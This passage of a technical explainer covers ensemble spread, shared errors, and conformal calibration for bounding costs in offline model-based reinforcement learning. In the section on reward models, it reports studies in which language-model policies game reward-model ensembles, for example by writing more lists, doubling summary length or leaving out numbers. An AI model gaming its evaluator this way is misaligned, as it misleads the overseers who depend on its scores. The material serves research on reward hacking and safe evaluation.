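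Over the first 100 steps, the length of the rollouts in policy training, the rank correlation between spread and error was 0.90. Errors tend to grow during a rollout, so almost anything that increases with time would correlate with them. Singh therefore also ranked the errors by the number of steps since the start, and spread ranked them more accurately.

The spread was far too small. Only 4.6 percent of the true values were within one spread of the prediction, compared with the 68 percent expected if the spread were calibrated. Reaching 68 percent would require multiplying the spread by 31. The required factor was 6.6 for a single step and 42 for all 368 predicted steps, so no constant multiplier could correct the spread in both cases.

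#### The shortfall at the first step

Even at the first step, where the model starts from the true state and has no earlier errors to compound, only 16 percent of the true values were within one spread. The factor of 6.6 means that about a third of the errors were more than 6.6 times the spread. A cost error of 7.1 times the spread, as in the made-up delivery example, is therefore plausible.

Singh also trained new ensembles of the same design and tested them on two recordings left out of training. Their spread had to be multiplied by 2.6 at the first step and by 13 over 100 steps. Some of the remaining gap between spread and true error probably comes from errors that all members share, which can't show up in the spread.

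#### Five members with one trunk

The five members share a large recurrent network, the trunk, which summarises the recent history. Each member adds only a small network that turns this summary into a prediction, so the members have 89 percent of their parameters in common. If the trunk loses some information about the robot's movement, all five members lose it.

For comparison, Singh trained separate models with no shared trunk. On 20 trajectories from held-out recordings, the ratio of error to spread improved by a factor of 1.8, and coverage rose by 6 percentage points. But the separate models had more parameters in total, and when Singh matched the capacity, there were too few data to confirm a gain. The experiment therefore limits how large the shared trunk's effect could be but does not isolate it.

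#### Feeding every member the same state

The released evaluation code averages the five members' predictions after every step, and all five continue from the average. This removes most of the disagreement before it can build up. Suppose one member's prediction drifts a millimetre to the left at each step and another's drifts a millimetre to the right. After 100 steps, they would be 200 millimetres apart if each continued from its own prediction, but only 2 millimetres apart if both restarted from the average at each step. The error can still accumulate, because the average may drift away from the truth.

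When Singh let each member of the released model continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the change closed about three quarters of the gap between spread and error. For example, an error of 16 times the spread would become about twice the spread. Ensembles whose members were also trained separately reached 60 percent coverage with five members on four trajectories and 48 percent with three members on 20 trajectories, both still short of 68 percent.

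These results favour running a policy separately in each ensemble member when the aim is to estimate a total cost. They don't show how far off the spread was in the original policy training, because the code there follows one member in each simulated environment, and Singh did not test that method.

#### The noise that each member predicts

Each member also predicts a standard deviation of its own, the kind of quantity that MOPO uses as a penalty. In the released model, it was 1,827 times smaller than the error at the first step. Singh traced this to the training objective. During training, the code draws a random value from the distribution that the member predicts and penalises its squared distance from the true value y. If the member predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the expected penalty is

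(μ − y)² + σ²

This objective is smallest when σ = 0, whatever μ is, so training pushes the predicted noise towards zero however noisy the robot's movements are. Singh confirmed this on artificial data with known noise. The predicted noise was too small by a factor of 22 with this objective, and 0.98 times the true value with the usual likelihood objective. The result shows that one line of code can give an uncertainty estimate the wrong scale, although Li and colleagues' penalty does not use the predicted noise.

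#### Rescaling the spread

The required factor grows with the number of steps, so Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each rollout length on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth. This resembles conformal calibration, which sets the width of a bound from observed errors. With these multipliers, the released model's coverage at one spread returned to within ten percentage points of 68 percent at every length.

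Coverage at two spreads was still only 84 percent over 100 steps, below the 95 percent a normal distribution would give, because very large errors were more common. A multiplier that is right for typical errors can therefore be too small for the rare large ones, and a safety bound has to hold in those cases too.

Singh's own models could be tested on recordings they had not seen, and the results were mixed. Over 100 steps, coverage across all the results was 67 percent, almost exactly the target. But only 72 of the 180 combinations of multiplier, recording and rollout length were calibrated. The spread was too wide in some of the others and too narrow in the rest, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

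#### How far the result reaches

Singh's data cover one robot with one gait on flat ground, and Singh did not train a policy, so the study can't show how much the wrong scale would harm a policy in practice. It is also unknown which of the ten recordings the released model was trained on. If it was trained on all of them, the spread was too small even on familiar data.

The exact factors may be specific to the released model. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested that model on their own recordings of a simulated ANYmal D and found it did no better than always predicting the average state. Singh's results with newly trained ensembles suggest that the problem is more general but can be less extreme.

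Zymla and colleagues also report a favourable result for the same kind of ensemble. They trained a five-member model with a shared trunk on about 6 million steps, and stopped each training rollout once the disagreement exceeded a threshold. This matched the accuracy of training with fixed 32-step rollouts while using 72 percent fewer simulated steps. The final model's error over 160 steps was also lower, at 0.389 compared with 0.429.

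Zymla and colleagues then replayed the same sequence of rollout lengths without checking the disagreement, and got an equally accurate model. The benefit therefore came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them as the model improved, and the disagreement was a good guide to when to lengthen them. This use only requires the disagreement to fall as the model improves. They note that their threshold is not calibrated for coverage or meant to certify rollouts after deployment.

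### Image-based models that drift back to familiar states

In Singh's test, the spread was too small but still rose with the error. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that spread and error can move in opposite directions in some image-based models.

These models learn from camera images. They compress what the robot has seen into an internal state and learn how each action changes that state. During a rollout the model receives no new images, so it predicts each state from its previous prediction. Berger and colleagues trained such models on four simulated tasks, five times each, and added an ensemble of five networks that predict the next internal state. They also trained a decoder that translates internal states into physical positions, to compare the predicted movement with the actual one.

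One experiment started 50-step rollouts from states with very low and very high disagreement, treating the high-disagreement states as out of distribution. For each rollout, the same actions were run in the simulator to measure the distance between the imagined and real positions.

In rollouts from unfamiliar states, the disagreement started high but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the position error kept growing. Some decline is likely when starting states are chosen for high disagreement, because part of an extreme value is usually chance. But the error also grew in rollouts from familiar states, where the disagreement stayed low throughout.

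Berger and colleagues attribute this to the model's internal states drifting towards regions that were common in training. Suppose the delivery robot's model simulates driving onto the ramp. After a few steps, it may be predicting ordinary warehouse floor, which appeared thousands of times in training. The ensemble members predict ordinary floor well, so they agree about what happens there, but the real robot would still be on the ramp.

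The evidence is weaker for this explanation than for the mismatch itself. It comes from two-dimensional plots of selected rollouts, and Berger and colleagues describe it as an observation, not a definitive finding. Vakalis looked for a similar pattern in the PreJEPA models. The models' predictions moved towards the training data, but not all of the signs Vakalis had specified in advance appeared.

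For comparison, Berger and colleagues plotted rollouts of an ensemble that uses physical states, such as positions and speeds, instead of images. From an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high. This instability is useful because an engineer can see from it that something is wrong. However, the comparison covers only one task, and models that use physical states can still have a spread of the wrong size, as Singh's robot model does.

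#### What the drift could mean for costs

Berger and colleagues compared the reward the image-based models predicted at each step with the simulator's reward for the same actions. The models also systematically overestimated rewards during rollouts, but their predictions were accurate when they received a new image at every step. A plausible reason for the overestimates is that the models had learned from increasingly successful policies, so they drifted towards high-reward states.

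They did not test costs. If the recorded policy was careful, the common states in its recordings would have low costs, and a rollout that drifted back to them would underestimate the cost of a risky action. The ensemble members would also agree on this low figure, so the spread would be small even though the cost error was positive. Both the mean-plus-k rule and the worst-member rule would then give a bound that is too low. If the recordings were full of collisions, the drift could make a safe policy look dangerous.

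A system that reacts to the first sign of disagreement might avoid the problem, since disagreement was high at the beginning of an unfamiliar rollout. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses disagreement this way, rejecting imagined situations as too unfamiliar when disagreement exceeds a threshold. Adding up a penalty over the whole rollout is riskier, because most of the later steps would contribute little.

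*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) describes a related safety filter that works with physical states and relies on the ensemble only within a "certain set" of states and actions. The paper assumes that, within this set, the average prediction is correct and the predicted noise is at least as large as the real noise. These assumptions would rule out the kind of shortfall that Singh measured at the first step, so anyone using the filter has to check that they hold.

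### Why a good policy is weak evidence of calibration

Policies trained with an ensemble penalty often perform well. For example, Zymla and colleagues trained policies in their robot model with penalties of different strengths. Without a penalty, the policies earned much more reward in the model than in the simulator, and this gap shrank as the penalty grew stronger. Such results don't by themselves show that the penalty measures the model's error well.

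This result is useful, but it requires only that disagreement rank predictions well by their error. If disagreement is higher where the model is wrong, a strong penalty keeps the policy away from those regions, and the remaining predictions are more accurate. A spread that is ten times too small works just as well if the penalty weight is ten times larger. Comparing an upper bound on cost with a fixed budget also requires the spread to have the right scale.

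The MOPO experiments by Yu and colleagues show that the final reward is a poor measure of a penalty's quality. Yu and colleagues compared penalties on two tasks that differed from the recorded behavior. In one, a robot that had been recorded running had to learn to jump. In the other, a four-legged robot had to walk at an angle to its recorded direction. The table shows the average reward over six training runs and the standard deviation between runs.

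| Penalty | Jumping | Walking at an angle |
|---|---|---|
| None | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| Disagreement between members | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| True error of the model | 3,819 ± 136 | not available |

On both tasks, the gap in reward between the disagreement penalty and the predicted standard deviation penalty is no larger than the variation between runs with the disagreement penalty. The last row shows that on the jumping task, a penalty equal to the model's true error led to a slightly lower reward than the predicted standard deviation did. Reward alone would therefore rank a perfect measure of error below an imperfect one.

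On an ordinary HalfCheetah dataset, MOPO's average reward was 6,406 with its usual penalty and 6,409 without one, so good performance on that dataset is not evidence for or against the penalty.

#### Failure with a perfect model

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the simulator itself. All the ensemble members would then make the same correct predictions, so error and disagreement would both be zero and the penalty would be exactly the right size everywhere. If model error were the main obstacle, the policies should have improved.

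Most scores collapsed when a perfect model replaced the learned one. On one Hopper dataset, MOBILE, a leading penalised method, scored 112.6 with the learned model and 6.1 with the perfect one, on a scale where 100 is roughly an expert's score. On five of nine datasets, the score fell by 84 to 96 percent. The result applies to every method of this type, because they all become the same algorithm once their penalties are zero.

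The cause is the short rollouts that these methods use to prevent errors from accumulating:

1. Each rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts only a few steps.
2. Some states are so far from the recordings that a rollout can reach them only on its last step. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states.
3. The critic, which estimates future reward, uses its estimate for this last state to update its estimate for the state before.
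4. No rollout ever continues from an edge-of-reach state, so the critic never gets to correct its estimate there.
5. The policy looks for high estimates and therefore steers towards states where the estimate happens to be too high. Later updates spread the overestimate to other states.

In a small test environment, Sims and colleagues solved the problem by correcting the estimates for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 percent of the states in training. On the benchmark, they trained several critics and used the lowest estimate, which is the worst-member rule for rewards. With the perfect model, the Hopper score rose from 6.1 to 107.2.

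A penalty can therefore help for the wrong reason. Edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the recordings, where the environment models also tend to disagree. Penalizing that disagreement keeps the policy away from these states, which stops the critic's estimates from growing out of control, even if the model's predictions there are accurate. Sims and colleagues found that the penalties of existing methods correlated with disagreement among critics. They also note that the learned models for these benchmarks are very accurate, and that model error could matter more elsewhere.

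A cost critic trained on short rollouts could underestimate the cost of some states and never correct the error. A policy trained to keep costs low would then steer towards those states. This could happen even if the dynamics ensemble were accurate, so its spread could be zero while the cost estimate was far too low.

#### Testing the bound itself

Good policies don't require an ensemble's disagreement, either. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) reports better results on D4RL with a single model than with ensembles. The model predicts the state variables one after another, each based on those before it, and its own predicted variance serves as the penalty. The paper concludes that good calibration over a single step is important for the final policy. Calibration may well help to produce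 good policies, but a good policy doesn't show that the penalty was calibrated.

Even a direct test of calibration can miss important cases. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that predictions can be calibrated on average but not for the plans that a system selects. It also notes that existing evidence does not establish calibration for rare hazards.

Measuring how often a cost bound holds requires repeating the whole procedure, from collecting the data to running the chosen policy, many more times than the five or six training runs usual in this field. A bound that holds only 80 percent of the time has a 33 percent chance of holding in every one of five independent runs.

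## When all members make the same mistake

Five models can agree because they are all right or because they are all wrong in the same way. To separate the two cases, write each member's error as a shared part c, equal for all members, plus a private part uᵢ:

J_c − xᵢ = c + uᵢ

The five members of the delivery robot's ensemble underestimate the cost by 12, 11, 10, 9 and 8. They share an error of 10 because the records omit the ramp collisions, and their individual errors are the remaining 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Averaging the predictions cancels the individual errors but leaves the shared one. The spread reflects only the individual errors, because the shared error moves all five predictions by the same amount.

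### How correlated errors change the ratio of error to spread

Suppose that all the parts vary independently from one repetition to the next and average zero, and that every member's error has variance v. The correlation r between two members' errors is then the fraction of v that comes from the shared part. The shared part has variance r·v and each private part has variance (1 − r)·v, which gives

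expected squared error of the mean = v·( r + (1 − r)/M )

expected squared spread = v·(1 − r)·(M − 1)/M

The two add up to v, as the ambiguity identity requires. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) derives the same formulas for ensembles of models that grade a language model's answers.

With five members and r = 0, the mean's squared error is 0.2v and the squared spread is 0.8v, so the typical error is √(0.2/0.8), or half the spread. At r = 0.9, these figures are 0.92v and 0.08v, and the typical error is 3.4 times the spread. If the errors are normal and the spread takes its typical value, the mean-plus-k rule with k = 2 fails when the mean underestimates the cost by more than 2/3.4 = 0.59 standard deviations of its error, which happens about 28 percent of the time. Chance variation in the spread, which the table accounts for, raises this to 29 percent.

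| Correlation r | Typical error in spreads, M = 5 | Typical error in spreads, very large M | Misses with k = 2, M = 5 | Misses with worst-member rule, M = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 22% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 29% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 43% | 45% |

The row for r = 0.5 gives coverages of 91 and 83 percent, the same as when the true cost behaves like one more independent draw from the members' distribution. In that case, the errors J_c − xᵢ have a correlation of 0.5, because they all contain the same J_c and each contains a separate xᵢ of equal variance. Anyone who relies on those coverages therefore assumes that shared causes account for at most half of the error variance.

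Training more members helps little. As M grows, the ratio of error to spread approaches √(r/(1 − r)), which is 3 at r = 0.9. A hundred members would lower the miss rate for k = 2 from 29 to 25 percent. The worst-member rule improves more because its bound keeps rising with M, but with a hundred members it would still miss about 20 percent of the time.

These rates are for a shared error that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The robot's shared error is +10 in every repeat of the recording and training, so its bound would miss nearly every time.

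### Why the predictions don't reveal the correlation

Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' outputs alone don't determine the shared error. Adding any amount to the true value and the same amount to every member's error leaves the outputs unchanged. Correlation between the members' *predictions* can't substitute for r, because accurate members also give similar predictions.

Estimating r requires cases with known outcomes, and noise in measuring those outcomes can inflate the estimate. Suppose the shared and private parts of the error both have variance 2, so r is 0.5. If an engineer measures each policy's true cost from a few episodes, with a noise variance of 4, the same noise enters every member's apparent error. The shared variance then seems to be 6 out of 8, and r seems to be 0.75. Afrin and Shihab correct for this by using two independent measurements. For the robot, one would take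 the covariance between one member's errors against the first batch of episodes and another member's errors against the second. The noise in the two batches is unrelated, so it adds nothing to the covariance on average.

Searching for a low-cost policy tends to select policies whose costs the members underestimate together. If the error of the ensemble mean has variance V and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the estimate for the best-looking of K candidates is too optimistic by at most √(2·V·ln K) on average. For example, if each member's error has a standard deviation of 5 and there are 100 candidate policies, the limit with five members is 6.8 when their errors are uncorrelated and 14.6 when the correlation r between them is 0.9. Using fifty members would reduce the first limit to 2.1 but the second only to 14.4.

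### Shared errors that come from the records

The ramp is the simplest case: a hazard that the records don't contain. All the members lack the same information, whatever their starting weights.

A wrong cost label has the same effect even when the records cover every situation. Suppose the robot's bumper registers frontal collisions but not side scrapes. If a third of the true cost comes from scrapes, a policy with a true cost of 30 has a recorded cost of 20. Every member learns to predict 20, and adding records only makes their predictions agree more closely. A proxy (a stand-in for the cost someone cares about) can fail in the same way. If warehouse staff mostly mark fast driving as dangerous, all the members may learn that slow driving is safe, even across a fire exit.

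An unobserved variable can mislead the members even if every label is correct. Suppose using a ramp adds nothing to the cost when it is dry and 20 when it is wet, and it is wet half the time. The human operator who made the recordings used the ramp only on dry days, but the records don't include the weather. All the members therefore predict that using the ramp adds no cost. A new policy that uses the ramp every day would incur an extra cost of 10 on average.

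Finally, members trained on the same records are all affected by whatever is unusual about those records. If the robot happened to have few collisions that month, every member's estimate will be too low.

### Shared errors that come from the networks

Networks with the same structure and training tend to simplify a complicated relationship in the same way. Much of this comes from regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting chance details of its data, for example by stopping training early or keeping the weights small.

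In the synthetic regression by Jiménez and colleagues, where the networks smoothed over a rapidly oscillating curve and still agreed, each network also predicted how noisy the data were. The noise in the oscillating region was close to zero, but the networks predicted a lot of it. The usual training objective explains this. At its optimum, the predicted noise variance is

(true mean − predicted mean)² + true noise variance

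so the network counts its own systematic error as noise.

With 100 training records, the ordinary ensemble's average bias was 0.147 and its average variance was 0.007. With 500 records, the bias fell to 0.100 and the variance to 0.004, which corresponds to a spread of about 0.06. The bias was still over one and a half times the spread.

Suppose a doorway always costs the robot 0 when approached from one angle and 20 from a slightly different one. Networks that smooth over the difference would all predict a cost of 10, with a noise standard deviation of 10. Their predictions would have almost no spread, but a policy that always took the 20-cost angle would cost 10 more than predicted on every pass. Including the predicted noise in the margin would help here, but only because the records contain both angles.

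Sharing layers, as in Singh's robot model, makes the members even more alike. If the shared layers discard the angle of approach, no member can use it.

### Critics that learn from one target

With independent targets, each cost critic learns from its own prediction of the future cost from the next state. With shared targets, the algorithm combines all the critics' predictions into one cautious estimate and trains every critic towards it, so any error in that estimate affects all of them.

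Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, showed that shared targets can even reverse the intended caution. They studied critics for rewards, where the cautious estimate is the mean minus the spread, and found that shared targets were the most common choice in the literature. Their proof covers very wide networks. The same argument for costs goes as follows:

1. A critic's estimate for one action depends on its predictions at many recorded next states, each with some weight. A weight can be negative, because raising a network's output at one point can lower it at another.
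2. With independent targets, each member combines its own deviations from the mean using these weights, and the algorithm takes the standard deviation of the results. The margin cannot be negative.
3. With shared targets, the algorithm takes the standard deviation at each next state first and applies the weights afterwards. If the negative weights fall on large standard deviations, the margin is negative.

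Suppose an estimate depends on two next states with weights of 1 and −0.5, and the members' standard deviations at those states are 1 and 4. Shared targets give a margin of 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, so the supposed upper bound lies below the plain estimate. With independent targets, if the deviations at the two states are uncorrelated, the margin is √(1² + 0.5² × 4²) ≈ 2.2.

To check that shared targets can turn the penalty into a bonus outside the theory of wide networks, Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 small random problems with linear critics and discarded those in which the calculation would diverge. In 221 of the remaining problems, this reversal occurred for at least one state and action.

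The choice also mattered on a harder benchmark, in which a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. Ensembles of four and 64 critics with shared targets both failed to solve it. With independent targets and 64 critics, the policies scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two tasks in the largest maze, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 39.6 and 47.5. The code for shared and independent targets differs by two lines. Critics that shared every layer except the last also failed with most settings.

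Good scores are not evidence of coverage, though. The successful runs also subtracted four or eight spreads, far more than the 0.5 to 2 that the cost methods add. Even then, Ghasemipour and colleagues needed an extra penalty on unrecorded actions for some narrow datasets, such as those with only expert behaviour. They argue that an ensemble can't predict the value of bad actions accurately if it has never seen any. Independent targets remove an error that the training procedure creates, but every critic still learns from the same recorded costs.

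### Reward models that a policy can fool together

Language-model developers ran into the same problem with reward models, networks trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers. In 2023, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested in *Helping or Herding?* whether ensembles prevent reward hacking, where a policy gets a high score by exploiting errors in the reward model.

In one study, researchers trained five language models from scratch (pretraining), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times on preference data, using different seeds. All 25 resulting reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. When answers were selected because one reward model scored them highly, reward models from other pretraining runs gave those answers clearly lower scores, but models from the same run still scored them too highly. The models from the same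 run shared some errors because they started from the same pretrained network.

Ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this on summaries, using each ensemble's average score to pick the best of several candidates. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one 90 percent of the time when the pretraining seeds differed, 87.3 percent when only the fine-tuning seeds differed, and 85.3 percent with a single reward model.

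Even the better ensembles did not prevent reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against one, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with 8 percent in the human preference data. Summarization models trained for quality doubled the length of their summaries, and those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. All the ensemble members rated these changes as improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves to answers far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

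The cautious rules did not solve this either. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score did worse overall than the alternatives, and that subtracting one standard deviation usually gave about the same result as the mean. In 2026, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models on mathematics problems and found that neither taking the lowest score nor penalizing disagreement led to measurably better answers than using the mean. Their comparison could have detected only large differences, because the language model that wrote the answers solved just 3 percent of the problems.

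The larger reward model used as the judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. A second judge, not trained on those data, detected more reward hacking. Likewise, checking a cost ensemble against another model trained on the same recordings can miss the errors the check is meant to find.

### How strongly separately built models correlate

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 directly measure the correlation between errors. They cover language models and disease forecasts rather than cost critics, but they show what values of r can occur when different groups built the members.

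*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, the typical error of a three-member ensemble would be 2.4 times the spread between its members. Part of the correlation may come from chance in the outcomes, which affects every forecaster's error in the same way.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured error correlations in rough numerical estimates on four datasets. The correlation was 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models. On one dataset, using different models lowered it from 0.91 to 0.59. In a five-member ensemble, that drop would reduce the typical error from 3.5 times the spread to 1.4 times, which is a large improvement, but the spread would still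 understate the error.

It is less clear how different the models have to be. In that study, models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than models from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that models with the same developer or architecture more often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models were more correlated, even across developers. Choosing the five most accurate models available could therefore produce an ensemble whose members make the same mistakes.

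Disease forecasting models also share errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that an ensemble of COVID-19 forecasts had about 34 percent less error than a simple baseline. An ensemble of 28 equally good models with unbiased, uncorrelated errors would have had 97 percent less. The actual models fell into a few clusters, and correlations within a cluster were often above 0.95.

### What the remedies can reduce

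The usual remedies are to train the members separately, with no shared layers or targets, to mix model types, and to resample the data. The table shows which sources of shared error each remedy can reduce.

| Source of shared error | Separate training | Different model types | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard missing from the records | no | only by luck | no |
| Wrong or proxy cost label | no | no | no |
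| Unobserved variable | no | no | no |
| Unusual sample of records | no | partly | partly |
| Common architecture and regularisation | no | yes | no |
| Shared layers | yes | yes, if fully separate | no |
| Shared training targets | yes | no | no |

Separate training has the best evidence, from the maze tasks and the pretraining experiment. It is the first change to make if the members share layers or targets.

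Mixing model types can reveal a simplification that models of one type share. At the doorway, a decision tree might separate the two angles that the networks fail to distinguish, and their disagreement would be a useful warning. Different models may also extrapolate differently to the ramp, but none has any information about the collisions there, so a high prediction would be correct only by luck.

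Resampling helps when something important appears in only a few records. If the robot collided on the ramp once, each resampled dataset has about a 63 percent chance of including that record, so some members would learn from it and others would not. If the original data contains no collisions, the resampled datasets won't either. Jain and Bates found that resampling can also have little effect in practice. For predictions of New York taxi journey times, Jiménez and colleagues found an average variance of 0.0082 with resampling and 0.0083 without it, compared with 0.0129 when they repeated the whole process with new data.

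No method of building an ensemble corrects a wrong label or supplies a missing variable. Fixing those errors requires a better sensor, a corrected record or data from another source.

#### Forcing the members to disagree

An engineer can also add a term to the training objective that rewards disagreement. Suppose this term spreads the robot's predictions to 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The mean stays at 20, but the spread rises from 1.41 to 7.07, so k = 2 now gives a bound of 34.1. This covers the true cost of 30, but the original predictions give the same bound with k = 10. The term's strength determines the margin, and nothing in the records connects that strength to the danger of the ramp.

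The correlation between members' errors can also fall without the estimate improving. Suppose the shared part of each member's error has a variance of 9 and the private part a variance of 1, so the correlation r is 0.9. If a diversity term raises the private variance to 9, r falls to 0.5, and coverage with five members and k = 2 rises from 71 to 91 percent. But as Afrin and Shihab note, diversity does not remove a shared error. The shared variance is still 9, and the mean's expected squared error rises from 9.2 to 10.8.

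Forcing members to disagree may improve the ranking of the spread, which a larger k cannot do. The records keep the members' predictions close in familiar situations, so a diversity term can push them apart mainly in unfamiliar ones. But the term doesn't ensure that the spread has the right scale. In the example, a private variance of 9 gives 91 percent coverage only because the shared variance is also 9. To get that coverage, an engineer would have to know the shared variance before choosing the strength of the term, and it can't be determined from the members' predictions.

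## Calibrating spread against observed outcomes

Observed outcomes can reveal an error that all the ensemble's members share, which their predictions alone can't. The upper bound adds k spreads to the ensemble's prediction. If an engineer knows the true costs in a set of comparable cases, conformal calibration can use them to replace a guessed k with one that gives the bound a stated coverage.

### Choosing k from earlier cases

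Suppose the delivery robot's manufacturer has already equipped 19 other warehouses. In each one, it made recordings, trained a policy and an ensemble in the same way, and then ran the policy for so many episodes that the measured cost is practically exact. For a new warehouse and a permitted error rate a, the procedure is:

1. For each of the n earlier cases, compute the ratio (true cost − mean prediction) / spread.
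2. Sort the ratios from lowest to highest.
3. Compute (n + 1)(1 − a) and round it up to a whole number. The ratio at this rank is k.
4. In the new case, use m + k·s as the upper bound.

In one warehouse, for example, the ensemble predicted a mean cost of 14 with a spread of 2, and the true cost was 17, so the ratio is 1.5. Let the 19 ratios be

−1.8, −1.1, −0.7, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6, 3.1, 3.4, 4.8

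For 95 percent coverage, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so k is 4.8. With the robot's mean of 20 and spread of 1.41, the bound is 26.8, which exceeds the budget of 25, so the policy fails. For 90 percent coverage, the rank is 18, k is 3.4 and the bound is 24.8, so the policy passes. With a guessed k of 2, the bound would have covered the true cost in only 14 of the 19 earlier warehouses.

Even the 95 percent bound is below the robot's true cost of 30. This is compatible with the stated coverage, which allows one failure in twenty.

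### Why the coverage holds

The proof assumes only that the n earlier ratios and the new one are exchangeable. The new ratio is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the ratios are sorted.

Let j be the rank from step 3. The bound fails exactly when the new ratio is higher than the j-th lowest of the earlier ones. At least j ratios are then below it, so it ranks j + 1 or higher among all n + 1 ratios. There are n + 1 − j such ranks, so the probability of failure is at most (n + 1 − j)/(n + 1). Since j is at least (n + 1)(1 − a), this is at most a. If no two ratios are equal, the coverage is also at most 1 − a + 1/(n + 1), so the bound is not needlessly loose.

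The rank must not exceed n, or no ratio has that rank. For 95 percent coverage, this requires 0.95·(n + 1) ≤ n, so n must be at least 19. With 18 cases, the rank would be 19 and the only valid k would be infinite. Coverage of 99 percent requires at least 99 cases.

Conformal calibration uses the same counting as the worst-member rule with 19 members, but it assumes that the new warehouse behaves like another earlier warehouse, rather than that the true cost behaves like another member's prediction. This assumption is plausible if the manufacturer's customers keep coming from the same market. It fails if the manufacturer used to turn down sites with loading ramps and has just started accepting them.

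The stated coverage is an average over possible sets of earlier cases, so the actual coverage of a k computed from one small set can differ substantially from it. With 19 cases and continuous ratios, there is a 14 percent chance (0.9¹⁹) that the resulting k covers fewer than 90 percent of future warehouses. With 199 cases, the chance is below 1 percent.

The manufacturer must also choose the policy in the new warehouse the same way it did in the earlier ones. If it now compares a hundred policies and picks the one with the lowest bound, the selection effect described earlier returns. The ratios from the 19 warehouses already include that effect only if the manufacturer made the same comparison in all of them.

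### What the spread still contributes

The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the spread. If every spread is ten times too small, every ratio is ten times too large, so k is also ten times larger and the bounds stay the same. Calibration therefore removes any scale error that is the same in all cases. The spread only determines how the margin varies between cases, and a spread that ranks cases poorly makes the bounds wide instead of invalid.

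Suppose half of all policies are easy to predict, with a cost error of 2, and half are hard, with a cost error of 10. The table compares three ensembles, each calibrated to 95 percent on many cases.

| Spread on easy / hard policies | Calibrated k | Margin on easy policies | Margin on hard policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 5 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 / 3 | 3.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 / 1 | 10 | 50 | 10 |

All three bounds cover the true cost. The first ensemble ranks the policies correctly, and its bound adds no unnecessary margin. The second does not distinguish easy policies from hard ones, so easy policies get the margin that hard ones need. The third ranks the policies in reverse, and using its bound would mean rejecting most of the easy ones.

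When ensemble members agree almost perfectly, dividing by their tiny spread gives a huge ratio. *Data-Driven Modeling of Molten Chloride Corrosion Using Static Test Data* (2026), which predicts how fast molten salt corrodes metal, scales its errors by the disagreement between four models and includes a constant, the median disagreement, to stabilize the result. For costs, one can divide by s + b instead of s, where b is such a constant, and use m + k·(s + b) as the bound. A policy on which all the members agree then still gets a margin of k·b.

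Tests in materials science show how much calibration can change coverage. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) compares intervals meant to cover 90 percent of samples. Intervals from a resampled ensemble covered 65.0 percent of the test samples, while ordinary conformal intervals covered 91.8 percent and were about twice as wide. The ensemble was at a disadvantage because its intervals reflected uncertainty about the average strength but not the variation between individual samples.

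Even a calibrated bound can fail much more often in one kind of case than in another, as the Bayesian bound did in warehouses with a dangerous ramp. *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (2026), a paper on nuclear physics data, points out that too much coverage in some cases must come with too little in others.

A spread that ranks errors well reduces this problem because it widens the bound where errors are larger. *Development and Evaluation of Conformal Prediction Methods for QSAR* (2023), which predicts properties of molecules for drug research, uses an ensemble's mean and standard deviation in this way. According to the paper, coverage for individual molecules should be approximately right if the standard deviation reflects their relative uncertainty. The alternative is to calibrate each group separately, but 95 percent coverage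 for warehouses with ramps would then require at least 19 earlier warehouses with ramps.

### Steps, episodes and policies

Few engineers have 19 finished projects to learn from. They usually have one set of recordings, which they can divide into steps or episodes. How they divide it determines what the bound applies to.

#### Single steps

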